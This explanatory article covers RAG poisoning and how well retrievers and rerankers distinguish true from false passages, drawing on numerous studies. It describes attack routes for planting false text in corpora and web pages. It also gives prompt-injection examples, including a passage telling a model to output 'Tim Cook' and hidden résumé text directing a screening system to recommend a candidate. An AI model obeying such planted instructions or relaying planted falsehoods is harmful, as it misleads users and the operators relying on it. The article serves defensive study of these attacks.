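# RAG Poisoning and the Factual Reliability of Retrievers

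## How does retrieval-augmented generation work, and where can false text enter?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched from a collection of documents before it answers a question. Without them, the model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it retained in its weights from training. That knowledge stops at a cut-off date and has gaps in specialist fields, which models sometimes fill with fluent but made-up text. RAG lets an operator supply newer or more specialised text without retraining the model. Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing search and the answer engine Perplexity all use it, as do company chatbots that answer from internal files.

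RAG poisoning means planting or altering text in the document collections or web pages that a system searches, so that the system gives false or slanted answers. It works because the search step ranks passages by how closely they match the question, without checking whether they are true. Innocent mistakes can reach the model the same way.

### From documents to an answer

The document collection is called the corpus. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often called "chunks", because a whole document is too long and covers too many topics to compare precisely with one question. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues took a 20 December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, removed tables and infoboxes, and split the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's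 title attached.

The retriever must find a handful of useful passages among millions. The older method is keyword search, most often with a scoring formula called BM25, which scores passages by how well they match the question's words, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for passage length. BM25 works well only when the question and passage share vocabulary. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about who "the bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, where the passage with the answer describes an actor who played "the villain Sauron".

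A dense retriever gets round the mismatch by comparing learned vectors. One neural network, the question encoder f_Q, turns the question Q into a list of numbers, and a passage encoder f_T does the same for each passage T. Some systems use a single network for both jobs. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, a much-cited attack on such systems, the score of a passage is

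S(Q,T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where sim is a measure of how close two vectors are. A common choice is cosine similarity, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two vectors' lengths:

cos(a,b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Karpukhin and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers and left out the division, which makes no difference for vectors of length one. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k, and they say k is typically between 20 and 100.

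The two encoders process the question and the passage separately. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that a network reading both together could compare them more finely, but the system then couldn't compute passage vectors in advance and would have to process the whole corpus for every question. Their retriever therefore reduces each passage to a single vector before it receives the question. Even so, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a keyword method. BM25 did better on one dataset, SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage and so tended to repeat its words.

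Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, write the retriever's score as sim(f_r(q), f_r(c)) and the reranker's as f_rr(q,c), a single function of both texts that doesn't first turn each into a separate vector. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe such joint scoring as more accurate but requiring more computation, which is why operators run it only on the retriever's shortlist. According to Nie and colleagues, dense retrievers score passages mainly by overall similarity in meaning, while rerankers give higher scores to passages that are locally coherent and state an answer explicitly. The reranker's score still measures relevance, so a passage that plainly states a wrong answer can also score highly.

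Finally, software combines the operator's standing instructions, the question and the surviving passages into one input, and a language model, called the generator, writes a reply from it.

### What training teaches a retriever

The encoders learn their sense of closeness from examples, and the dominant method is contrastive learning, as Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, describe. Each example consists of a question q, a matching passage p⁺ and several non-matching passages, the negatives. Training lowers this loss:

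L = −log [ exp(sim(q,p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q,p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the matching passage and all the negatives. The temperature τ is a fixed number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. One can read the fraction as the probability of picking the matching passage from this set. Raising that probability means moving the question's vector and the matching passage's vector closer together and moving the negatives' vectors away from the question's.

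How well the encoders learn depends a good deal on which wrong passages, or "negatives", they are trained to tell apart from the right one. Random passages are too easy to rule out, so the encoders learn little from them. Karpukhin and colleagues used the passages that belonged to other questions in the same training batch, and added for each question one "hard" negative that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Later researchers had the partly trained retriever search the corpus for passages it currently confused with the right one. Wischounig and colleagues trace the effect on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, using a score based on how high the first relevant result ranks in the top ten. The score rose from 0.261 with negatives from the same batch to 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 with negatives found by the retriever itself.

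Some hard negatives are "false negatives", relevant passages that nobody had labelled as relevant, so training wrongly pushes them away from the query. One team estimated that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were in fact relevant. Researchers have put much work into removing false negatives, but that work only addresses whether the relevance labels are correct. The training loss has no term for whether the passages themselves are factually correct.

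Suppose someone asks when the fictional Harwick Bridge opened, and the true answer is 1931. The encoders in this example produce vectors of only two numbers, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| False: "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1913." | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| True: "Traffic first crossed the span at Harwick in 1931." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
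| Unrelated: a recipe for rye bread | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |

All the vectors have length one, so each cosine is the sum of products: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the true passage and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.0 for the false one. The false passage ranks first because its wording is closer to the question's. If k is 1, the generator receives only the false date, and if k is 2, it receives both dates, but the scores don't indicate which is correct.

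Using the same numbers in the loss, with τ set to 1, the true passage as the match and the recipe as the only negative, L is about 0.324. With the false passage as the match instead, L falls to about 0.313, so the false passage is a slightly better match under the training objective. The formula could in principle push falsehoods away if the false passage were included as a negative. With the true passage as the match and the other two as negatives, L rises to about 0.885, and training would start to separate the two dates. But that requires training data in which false passages are labeled. Karpukhin and colleagues' data came close by accident, since their matching passages contained the known correct answer and their BM25 negatives did not. However, Wikipedia rarely contains two passages that contradict each other on the date of a bridge, so training would have given the encoders few examples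 of a true statement paired with a false version of it.

Similarity also does a poor job of separating near-identical items. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) proposes measuring how crowded a question's neighbourhood is by averaging the cosines between the retrieved items. When the average is high, similarity to the question may fail to pick out the right item. A false passage about the same bridge would fall in such a crowded neighbourhood.

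A passage can be relevant to a question without containing the answer, so *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) distinguishes similarity of meaning from answerability. Even a passage that does contain an answer can be false. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) observe in *Fact or Facsimile?* that most RAG systems assume retrieved passages are both relevant and reliable, but nothing in the scoring rule or the loss supports the assumption of reliability.

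### Three ways in for false text

False text can enter through honest errors already in the corpus. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares two machine-written encyclopedias on the subjects of Wikipedia's 1,000 most-edited articles: Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and LLMpedia, which was generated from a language model's own knowledge. When checked against Wikipedia, 1.8% of Grokipedia's content was false and another 19.1% was unverifiable, compared with 0.8% and 13.3% for LLMpedia. Yet Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, with a word-overlap score of 0.493 to LLMpedia's 0.256. Using Wikipedia as the standard limits the comparison, although a second check against the wider web ranked the two the same way. This is a problem for retrieval because the text that more closely resembled the trusted source was less accurate.

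A correct passage can also become false over time. A passage in the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia correctly named Theresa May as British prime minister. It has been wrong since July 2019, but its vector is unchanged.

Someone may also plant a passage in a closed corpus, a collection that an operator stores and indexes. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques against AI systems, says in *Retrieval Content Crafting* that an attacker can break into the database or abuse the ordinary process by which documents get into it. The second route can be as simple as leaving a file where the system will index it. Zou and colleagues add that an insider who already has permission to write to a company's knowledge base could plant text there. Outsiders can also plant text in a corpus copied from a public source, because whatever is on the page when the operator copies it goes into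 the index. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

When a system searches the live web to answer a question, an attacker can feed it false text without access to anyone's database. The system may fetch any page the search engine ranks highly enough, so the attacker can publish a fake news story, set up a website or add to a page of user-generated content, such as a Reddit thread, and wait for the search to find it. The operator of a closed corpus can inspect documents before adding them, but an operator who relies on live search can only filter pages after the search returns them.

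Most of the research on attacks concerns planted text. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 attack papers by the point at which the attacker first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker poisons the knowledge source before retrieval, and in 5 the attacker tampers with the query, the ranking or the retriever itself. Most of the rest cover attacks that extract private documents, which is a different problem. Of 56 papers on defences, only 4 describe defences that act mainly at the knowledge source. These counts show what researchers have studied, not how often each kind of attack happens or how much damage planted text does compared with ordinary error.

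### Poisoning and its neighbours

People confuse two other attacks with RAG poisoning. One is prompt injection, which plants instructions instead of false statements. In an example from Zou and colleagues about who runs OpenAI, a poisoned passage states that Tim Cook has been the company's CEO since 2024, while an injected passage tells the model to output "Tim Cook" whenever someone asks. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a page from the security non-profit OWASP, describes a job applicant who hides white text on a white background in a résumé, telling the screening system to recommend the candidate. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this kind of attack indirect prompt injection because it comes from a third party and not from the user. NIST attributes it to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

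A filter that looks for commands can catch the order to say "Tim Cook", but the false sentence about Tim Cook contains no command. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

Official terminology is less clear-cut than this. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and malicious instructions, and OWASP's page counts accidental contamination as data poisoning, whereas most attack papers use the term for deliberate acts. OWASP does list prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses separately in its top ten risks, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that they remain separate in the 2026 edition. Some attacks combine false information with malicious instructions.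 Xu and colleagues' survey sorts attacks by where they enter rather than by what they carry, so several of the 42 poisoning papers it counts use planted documents to deliver commands.

Training-data poisoning changes a model's weights by corrupting the examples it learns from. The attacker needs some control over the training data, and the effect stays in the model wherever people use it. RAG poisoning leaves the weights unchanged. The false passage has an effect only when the retriever returns it, and an operator who finds it can delete it and rebuild the index. Some attacks fall between the two categories, because the attacker poisons the data used to train the retriever so that it later favours certain passages.

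### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

Studies of poisoning usually report results for a white-box and a black-box attacker, but they define these terms differently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Zou and colleagues distinguish the two only by whether the attacker has the retriever's parameters. Their black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, and neither attacker can read the corpus or query the language model. Under NIST's definitions, their white-box attacker is therefore "gray-box", with partial knowledge, and their black-box attacker is more restricted than NIST's usual one. Nie and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can see the reranker's scores,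 which is a considerable advantage.

An attacker can realistically have white-box access to a retriever. Zou and colleagues point out that ChatRTX, a RAG program from the chipmaker NVIDIA, by default uses a retriever that anyone can download. An attacker may also know what protections are in place and redesign the attack to get around them, which is called an adaptive attack. NIST advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

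The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate. The attacker picks M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a wanted answer Rᵢ for each, and adds a set of malicious texts to the corpus. The attack success rate is then

ASR = (1/M) × (number of questions Qᵢ that the system answers with Rᵢ)

If an attacker targets 50 questions and the system gives the wanted answer to 40, the rate is 80%. The rate covers only the questions the attacker chose, so it isn't the system's overall error rate, and answers to other questions may not have changed at all. It also leaves out some failures on the chosen questions, since a refusal or a different wrong answer scores zero. The measure suits attackers who know the questions in advance, but 31 of the 64 attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey target questions nobody has asked yet or documents the attacker has not seen. Most experiments also have a single attacker.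 According to recent benchmark papers cited by Cui and Liu, the rate can mislead when several poisoners compete over the same question, as rival sellers of a product might.

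## Can retrievers and rerankers tell true statements from false ones?

Developers often build a retriever or reranker by further training a large language model to match questions with passages. This training does not reward truth, but the language model has already learned many facts. A retriever that keeps this knowledge might rank a true passage above a false one.

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much of this knowledge survives. They compared each of nine retrievers and three rerankers, mainly from the top of a public leaderboard, with the language model it was built from. Four of the retrievers come from the same model, Mistral-7B, so the 12 comparisons aren't fully independent.

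### Choosing one true sentence out of four

The test was FACTOR, which *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram et al., 2023) introduced to measure how readily a language model produces false statements. Each item contains the opening of a real document, called the prefix, and four possible next sentences, called completions. The true completion is the sentence that actually came next. A language model wrote the three false ones by making small changes to it, such as a different name, date or verb. In one Wikipedia item, a judge became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false completion changes the year to 1987, and in another he declined the post. Software discarded candidates that didn't contradict the original or that read unnaturally. People checked 414 of the false Wikipedia completions and found that 97.6% were false and 94.0% were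 fluent.

Wu and colleagues include an item about British legislation, with a prefix saying that "Telegraph Act" is a stock short title once used for laws on telegraphy.

| Version | What the sentence says about a bill for such an act |
|---|---|
| True completion | It "may have been known as a Telegraph Bill during its passage through Parliament" |
| One of the false completions | It "may have been known as a Wireless Bill during its passage through Parliament" |
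| True completion, reworded for a later test | In Parliament it "might have been referred to as the Telegraph Bill" |

The original language models, or base models, chose by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ) )

where P(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If an edit replaces the last token with one that has a probability of only 0.05, the perplexity rises to about 3.6. For each item, the base model's answer was the completion that gave the lowest perplexity when joined to the prefix. The assumption is that a model that has learned a fact will find the true version more predictable than the altered one.

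Retrievers can't choose this way because they produce vectors, not probabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore used the prefix as the query and added an instruction to find the factually correct completion. A retriever's answer was the completion whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the query's, and a reranker's was the completion with the highest relevance score.

Every retriever and reranker got fewer items right than its base model, by 12 to 43 percentage points (median 28). Base models typically scored 60–70% and retrievers 25–35%. The best retriever, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, scored 33.3%, against 67.4% for its base model. Some rerankers scored higher than the retrievers.

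### Has training erased the knowledge?

Guessing would get 25% right, so the retrievers were barely using anything that separates the true sentence from the others. The best one, at 33.3%, did do better than chance. A later test in the same study needed 1,000 different completions, which the smallest FACTOR set is too small to supply. On the next smallest, with 1,036 items, 33.3% would be about six standard errors above 25%.

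Wu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes a model lose some of its factual knowledge. Their comparison can't show that, because it scores the base model by perplexity and the retriever by cosine similarity. Perplexity is calculated from every token, including the altered word, whereas cosine similarity is calculated after each sentence has been compressed into a single vector. A retriever could still hold the fact in its weights, but the compression could keep it from affecting the score. Separating the two explanations would require scoring both models by the same rule, for instance by comparing vectors from the base model too.

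FACTOR also gives base models an advantage that has little to do with judging truth. The true completion comes from a real document, and a model trained on that document may assign the completion a high probability because those exact words were in its training data. Muhlgay and colleagues guarded against this by using documents that their test models hadn't been trained on. The base models in *Fact or Facsimile?* are newer, and their developers very likely trained them on Wikipedia.

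Continuing a text is also a different task from answering a question. Retrievers are trained on questions, and the Telegraph Act prefix doesn't contain one. Either sentence about the bill would be an on-topic continuation. The wording "may have been known as" also makes it hard to call the "Wireless Bill" version false.

A more recent experiment uses real questions and looks directly at whether the knowledge is still there. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers on simple facts, such as the country of which Mukul Roy is a citizen. They paired the true answer, India, with a wrong answer of the same type, Bulgaria. They then took each retriever's internal representation of an unfinished sentence ("Mukul Roy is a citizen of") and fed it to the part of the original language model that predicts the next word. This gave a knowledge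 score for each pair of answers:

x = log p(true answer) − log p(wrong answer)

A positive x means that the retriever's representation still favours the true answer. For the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), the 2020 model from Karpukhin and colleagues, x was positive in 15,929 of 20,000 pairs, or about 80%. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger recent retriever, it was positive in about 84%. Contriever had the lowest share, at 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Avigad and colleagues don't report the same counts for the models before retrieval training, so that training may have removed some knowledge, but much of it remains.

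The factual knowledge in a retriever also affects its ranking. Each retriever was tested on 1,000 facts for which its knowledge score was positive. For each fact, it ranked two passages that differed only in the answer, such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with Bulgaria. DPR ranked the true passage higher in 62.5% of cases, E5-large in 91.5% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 94.6%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 99.0% in the half of its sample with the highest knowledge scores. These rates overstate the retrievers' overall accuracy, because the sample excludes every fact for which the knowledge score pointed the wrong way. Still, 94.6% is much higher than *Fact or Facsimile?* would lead one to expect.

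Another comparison in the same paper suggests that a large part of large retrievers' apparent ability to check easy facts comes from matching on a familiar answer, whatever the rest of the sentence asserts. Avigad and colleagues compared passages that address the question but give the wrong answer, such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", with passages that contain the expected word but don't address the question, such as "Mukul Roy died in India". Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the second kind of passage higher in 65.0% of cases and DPR in 36.6%. Avigad and colleagues count each of these as an error, though neither kind of passage is useful if the aim is to find a true answer to the question.

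They call this search-by-answer bias. It should make a retriever rank a planted passage lower if it contradicts something well known, but it should do the same to a correct passage about something that has changed since training. For example, a retriever that learned that Theresa May was prime minister could favour old pages that name her. On questions with several correct answers, all the retrievers they tested favoured passages with the answer the model had already learned. For an obscure fact, such as the date of a minor bridge, the model may have no stored answer to help it.

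### How much of the ranking depends on wording?

In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave SFR-Embedding-Mistral 1,000 candidates for each item instead of four, adding 996 completions drawn at random from other items. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. They describe this as acute sensitivity to the number of distractors, but a drop of 6.7 percentage points seems small for 996 added distractors.

A completion that ranks first among 1,000 also ranks first among its own four, so the 33.3% includes the 26.6%. About four in five of the original successes still ranked first after 996 other completions were added, where a random pick would succeed 0.1% of the time. In roughly nine out of ten failures, the true sentence ranked below at least one of its three near-identical false versions. The retriever was good at finding the right topic but poor at choosing among sentences that differ by a word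 or two.

The study also compares similarity scores to show that retrievers rely on surface similarity, but it describes the comparison in two ways. According to the abstract, true completions were significantly more similar to the query than false ones, which would mean that similarity carries some information about truth. The body of the paper instead reports that true completions had higher scores on items the model got right than on items it got wrong, for example 0.678 against 0.652 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Any scoring method would tend to produce this difference, even careful fact-checking, because an item counts as right when its true completion gets the highest score.

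The paraphrase test is better evidence. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the true completions so that they kept their meaning but resembled the query as little as possible. They then retested one retriever and one reranker on items each had previously got right, and accuracy fell to around 30%. (The text names the reranker as mxbai-rerank-large-v2, while the figure is labelled FollowIR-7B.)

Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Suppose a retriever that scores 33.3% really recognises the true sentence in a share k of items and guesses on the rest. Then

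k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.333

which makes k about 0.11. Two-thirds of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and if a retest reshuffled only the guesses, about half of the previously correct items would stay correct. The observed figure of about 30% is lower than that, so the rewording probably did do damage of its own. But only the true completion was reworded, while the false ones kept their original phrasing. Rewording all four, or one of the false ones, would show how much of the change came from wording alone.

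*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tests more directly whether similarity scores depend more on wording or on facts. Each test case has an original text, a rewrite that keeps the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one case, the original describes charged particles moving near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium. Detecting this change requires no knowledge of physics, because the original text is available for comparison. A small embedding model, F2LLM-v2-80M, placed the near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

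The rewrites averaged 574 words, though, compared with 116 for the originals. Length explains part of the gap, which was wider for longer rewrites, but the near-copies were clearly closer on average even in the quarter of cases where the text expanded least. Training the model on such cases raised its success rate from 0.42% to 29.37%, so the altered text was still closer most of the time.

Embeddings do react to a changed fact, but a large change of wording can easily outweigh that reaction. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that embeddings may seem unable to register the change because of how people run the tests. Reversing a statement usually takes one or two words, whereas restating it faithfully replaces most of them. The paper measures this difference by Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two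 combined. The overlap averaged about 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for restatements. Without correcting for overlap, reversals moved the embedding vector less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. Once overlap was matched, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36. An attacker can choose the wording of a planted passage, so matching the overlap makes the test of the embedding fairer but doesn't make the retriever safer.

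### Contradictions inside longer documents

Real collections often contain documents that look alike but give different values. *Facts as First Class Objects* cites records on the cancer drug erlotinib that differ in trial year, trial phase and measured potency. In a test with ten groups of four such documents, embedding search ranked the right one first 20% of the time. Picking at random from the right group would succeed 25% of the time, but the test was too small for the difference to mean much.

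Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built a far larger test of 63,372 document pairs. To make each pair, they had a language model find the sentence in a document that supported a claim and rewrite it to support the opposite, leaving the rest unchanged. In one pair, the original says that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal after an infection, and the edited version says that it often remains elevated. They then compared the scores each retriever gave the two versions for the same query.

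| Retriever | Original scored higher, all pairs | Original scored higher, edits under 2% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| Jina v5 small | 52.2% | 56.3% |

The two dense retrievers did little better than chance (50%). The two scores each one gave typically differed by about 0.01.

Abrishamchian and colleagues correctly say that BM25 separates the versions much better, but BM25 doesn't use knowledge of medicine or any other subject. An edit lowers the score if it removes a query word or makes the document longer, as adding a negation often does. Those effects are enough to make BM25 consistently score the original higher without detecting the contradiction. The dense retrievers' results also need careful interpretation, because a query gives a topic but usually doesn't specify which side of the claim the searcher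 wants. Both versions therefore deserve similar scores by the ordinary standard of relevance, although similar scores don't help someone who wants only true passages.

Avigad and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and in their test it ranked the true passage higher 94.6% of the time. I think the two results are compatible, but they come from very different conditions.

In the short test, the passage is one sentence, the disputed word is the answer to the question, and the sample includes only facts for which the model's stored answer is right. In the longer test, only one claim in a whole document changes, and the query may not be about that claim. Most passages in a working RAG system are closer to the second case. In these tests, retrievers are poor at separating true from false when the texts are nearly identical, although a large recent retriever can do very well on short statements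 about well-known facts.

### Are rerankers any better?

Rerankers should have an advantage, because most of them read the question and the passage together. The clearest evidence comes from NevIR, a test of negation. Each item has two almost identical documents that differ in a negation, such as "locked" and "unlocked". It also has two queries, one for each document. A system passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries.

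Guessing passes 25% of items, since it has a one-in-two chance on each query. A system that ignores the negation tends to put the same document first both times, which gets one query right and one wrong, and so fails. Scores below 25% are therefore a sign that a system isn't reacting to the negation. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, ran the test on a wide range of models:

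| Type | Model | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Retriever | DPR | 6.5% |
| Retriever | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.0% |
| Retriever | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Retriever | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reranker | bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 43.5% |
| Reranker | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model prompted to rerank | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model prompted to rerank | o3-mini | 77.3% |

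GritLM-7B was the only retriever to beat guessing. Most of the rerankers did too, and general-purpose language models did best, although some small ones scored no better than the retrievers. The leading models here date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested the NevIR documents in a search task. They combined keyword search with two kinds of learned retrieval, then used rerankers to reorder the top 20 results. The system passed 10.79% of items before reranking, 43.36% with a BGE reranker, and 58.99% with the language model Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4, and in 27% of cases it gave both documents the same grade, so the original search scores decided their order. These ties account for 61% of the remaining wrong orderings. Some of the errors may also reflect disputable labels,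 since human reviewers disagreed with the official answer in 5 of the 52 cases where they had a clear preference.

NevIR measures careful reading, not the ability to recognise truth. The query itself determines which document is right, so a reranker can pass without any information about whether the box was really locked. The Harwick Bridge query, however, gives no basis for choosing between the passages with different dates.

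Chen, Long and colleagues (2025) come closer to that situation in *SciRerankBench*. For questions drawn from scientific papers, they mixed 10 false passages with 90 ordinary ones. A language model made the false passages by changing numbers, names or causes in relevant ones. The main measure was the share of relevant passages that a reranker placed in its top ten. Rerankers that read the question and passage together did best. ColBERT, which processes them separately and then compares them word by word, scored 43.47%. LLM2Vec, which compares vectors made by a language model, scored 33.72%.

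Those two scores hardly changed, at 45.17% for ColBERT and 33.04% for LLM2Vec, when the misleading passages were merely similar to the question and lacked the answer. Both models seem to have had about as much trouble with any close lookalike as with false passages. The measure is also lenient, because a reranker can place every relevant passage in the top ten and still leave false ones beside them. When Chen and colleagues mapped the rankings before and after reranking, they found misleading passages still near the top in both of these settings. The false passages may also have been easier to spot than a skilled attacker's, since human raters found them less coherent than ordinary passages, at 4.38 out of 5 against 4.91.

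This is consistent with *Fact or Facsimile?*, where rerankers sometimes beat retrievers but did much worse than their base models. Rerankers are better than retrievers at capturing what a query and a passage mean, but there is much weaker evidence that they rank true answers above false ones when the query doesn't indicate which is true.

Greater sensitivity to contradiction isn't always useful, either. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, studied systems that help fact-checkers find existing fact-checks for claims circulating online. People often alter claims as they share them, and a negated claim still needs the same fact-check. "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" should both lead to the same article. On one dataset of tweets, negating the claims lowered the score of SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the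 best retriever in *Fact or Facsimile?*, by only 1.2 points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. It lowered sentence-t5-large's score by 27.2 points. Magomere and colleagues suggest that this is because Sentence-T5's developers used contradictory sentences as negatives in training, which taught the model to give them dissimilar embeddings.

Adding a reranker made the better retrievers more sensitive to negation. The loss grew from 1.2 to 6.4 points for SFR-Embedding-Mistral and from 0.5 to 7.6 points for NV-Embed-v2. This sensitivity helps a reranker on NevIR, but it was a handicap here because someone checking a false claim needs to find the page that contradicts it.

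## What makes a retriever prefer a passage that lacks the answer?

In most of the tests so far, the competing passages gave different answers to the same question. A retriever can also fail more simply, by ranking a passage that gives no answer above one that does. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for text features that cause this. They first examined 60 failed searches with a tool that measures how much each word contributes to the similarity score. Long documents played a part in 55% of the failures, a missing answer in 32%, a mismatch in the exact form of a name in 18%, repetition in 10% and the position of the answer in 3%. They then tested these features one at a time.

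### Pairs of passages that differ in one feature

The passages come from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). Researchers usually use it to train software for relation extraction, the task of pulling such facts out of text. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation, so "educated at" becomes "Where was ___ educated?" The subject fills the blank, and the object is the answer.

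They kept only questions for which a single sentence in the article, which they call the evidence sentence, contained both the subject and the answer. Because the annotations also show which other sentences mention the subject, they could assemble passages sentence by sentence and control what each passage contained. Each test has 250 questions, with two passages per question.

| Feature | Question | Passage that scored higher | Passage that scored lower |
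|---|---|---|---|
| Length | What series is "Lost Verizon" part of? | One sentence calling it an episode of *The Simpsons* | The same sentence, followed by a summary of the plot |
| Position | Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of? | Opens by calling Sung a South Korean professor | Ends with that sentence, after a list of other people named Won-yong |
| Exact name | When was Seyhun born? | Calls the architect "Seyhun" | Calls the architect "Houshang Seyhoun" |
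| Repeated name | Where was James Paul Maher born? | Gives the birthplace, then names Maher twice more | Gives the birthplace, then continues without the name |
| Presence of the answer | What is the sister city of Leonessa? | Opens with Leonessa's twinning with Gonesse | Opens with Leonessa's location in central Italy |

In the first four tests, both passages contain the answer, so the preferences aren't errors in themselves. The one-sentence version is enough for someone who wants to know which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. The preferences cause harm when a passage without the answer has the favoured features.

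Fayyaz and colleagues measured each preference with a paired t-test. For every question they subtracted one passage's score from the other's, and then calculated

t = (average difference) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a t beyond 1.97 in either direction would arise less than 5% of the time if the retriever had no real preference. The statistic measures how consistent a preference is, and it grows with the number of pairs, so a large t doesn't by itself mean a large gap in scores. In the test of exact names, t ran from 13.3 to 17.2 across six retrievers. Dividing by √250 puts the average difference at 0.84 to 1.09 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the retrievers preferred the exact match in roughly 80–86% of pairs.

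Length, exact names and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. The presence of the answer often had less effect than these distractions. The two Dragon models, which had the best results on an ordinary search benchmark, gave the answer the most weight. The original Contriever, trained without labelled questions, tended to score the passage *without* the answer higher. The test of the answer's effect is a little less controlled than the others, because Fayyaz and colleagues replaced the evidence sentence with another about the same subject, which changed more than the answer.

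### Combining the preferences

The combined test uses a passage that has several favoured features but lacks the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues call this passage the foil. When the question is who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil gives the title twice, followed by a sentence about the game's mixed reviews. The competing passage gives the answer, Ubisoft, between two copies of the same four sentences from an article about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

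A retriever that chose at random would pick the passage with the answer half the time. None of the eight retrievers reached 10%.

| Retriever | Chose the true answer over the foil | Chose the true answer over a foil with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | 0.0% |
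| COCO-DR | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | not reported |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | not reported |

For the last column, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the foil an extra sentence containing a wrong answer. GPT-4o supplied a plausible replacement for the real answer, so the passage now names Electronic Arts as the publisher. The paper's main text reports that retrievers preferred this poisoned passage in 100% of cases, but the full results give 100% for five retrievers and 98.8% for the original Contriever.

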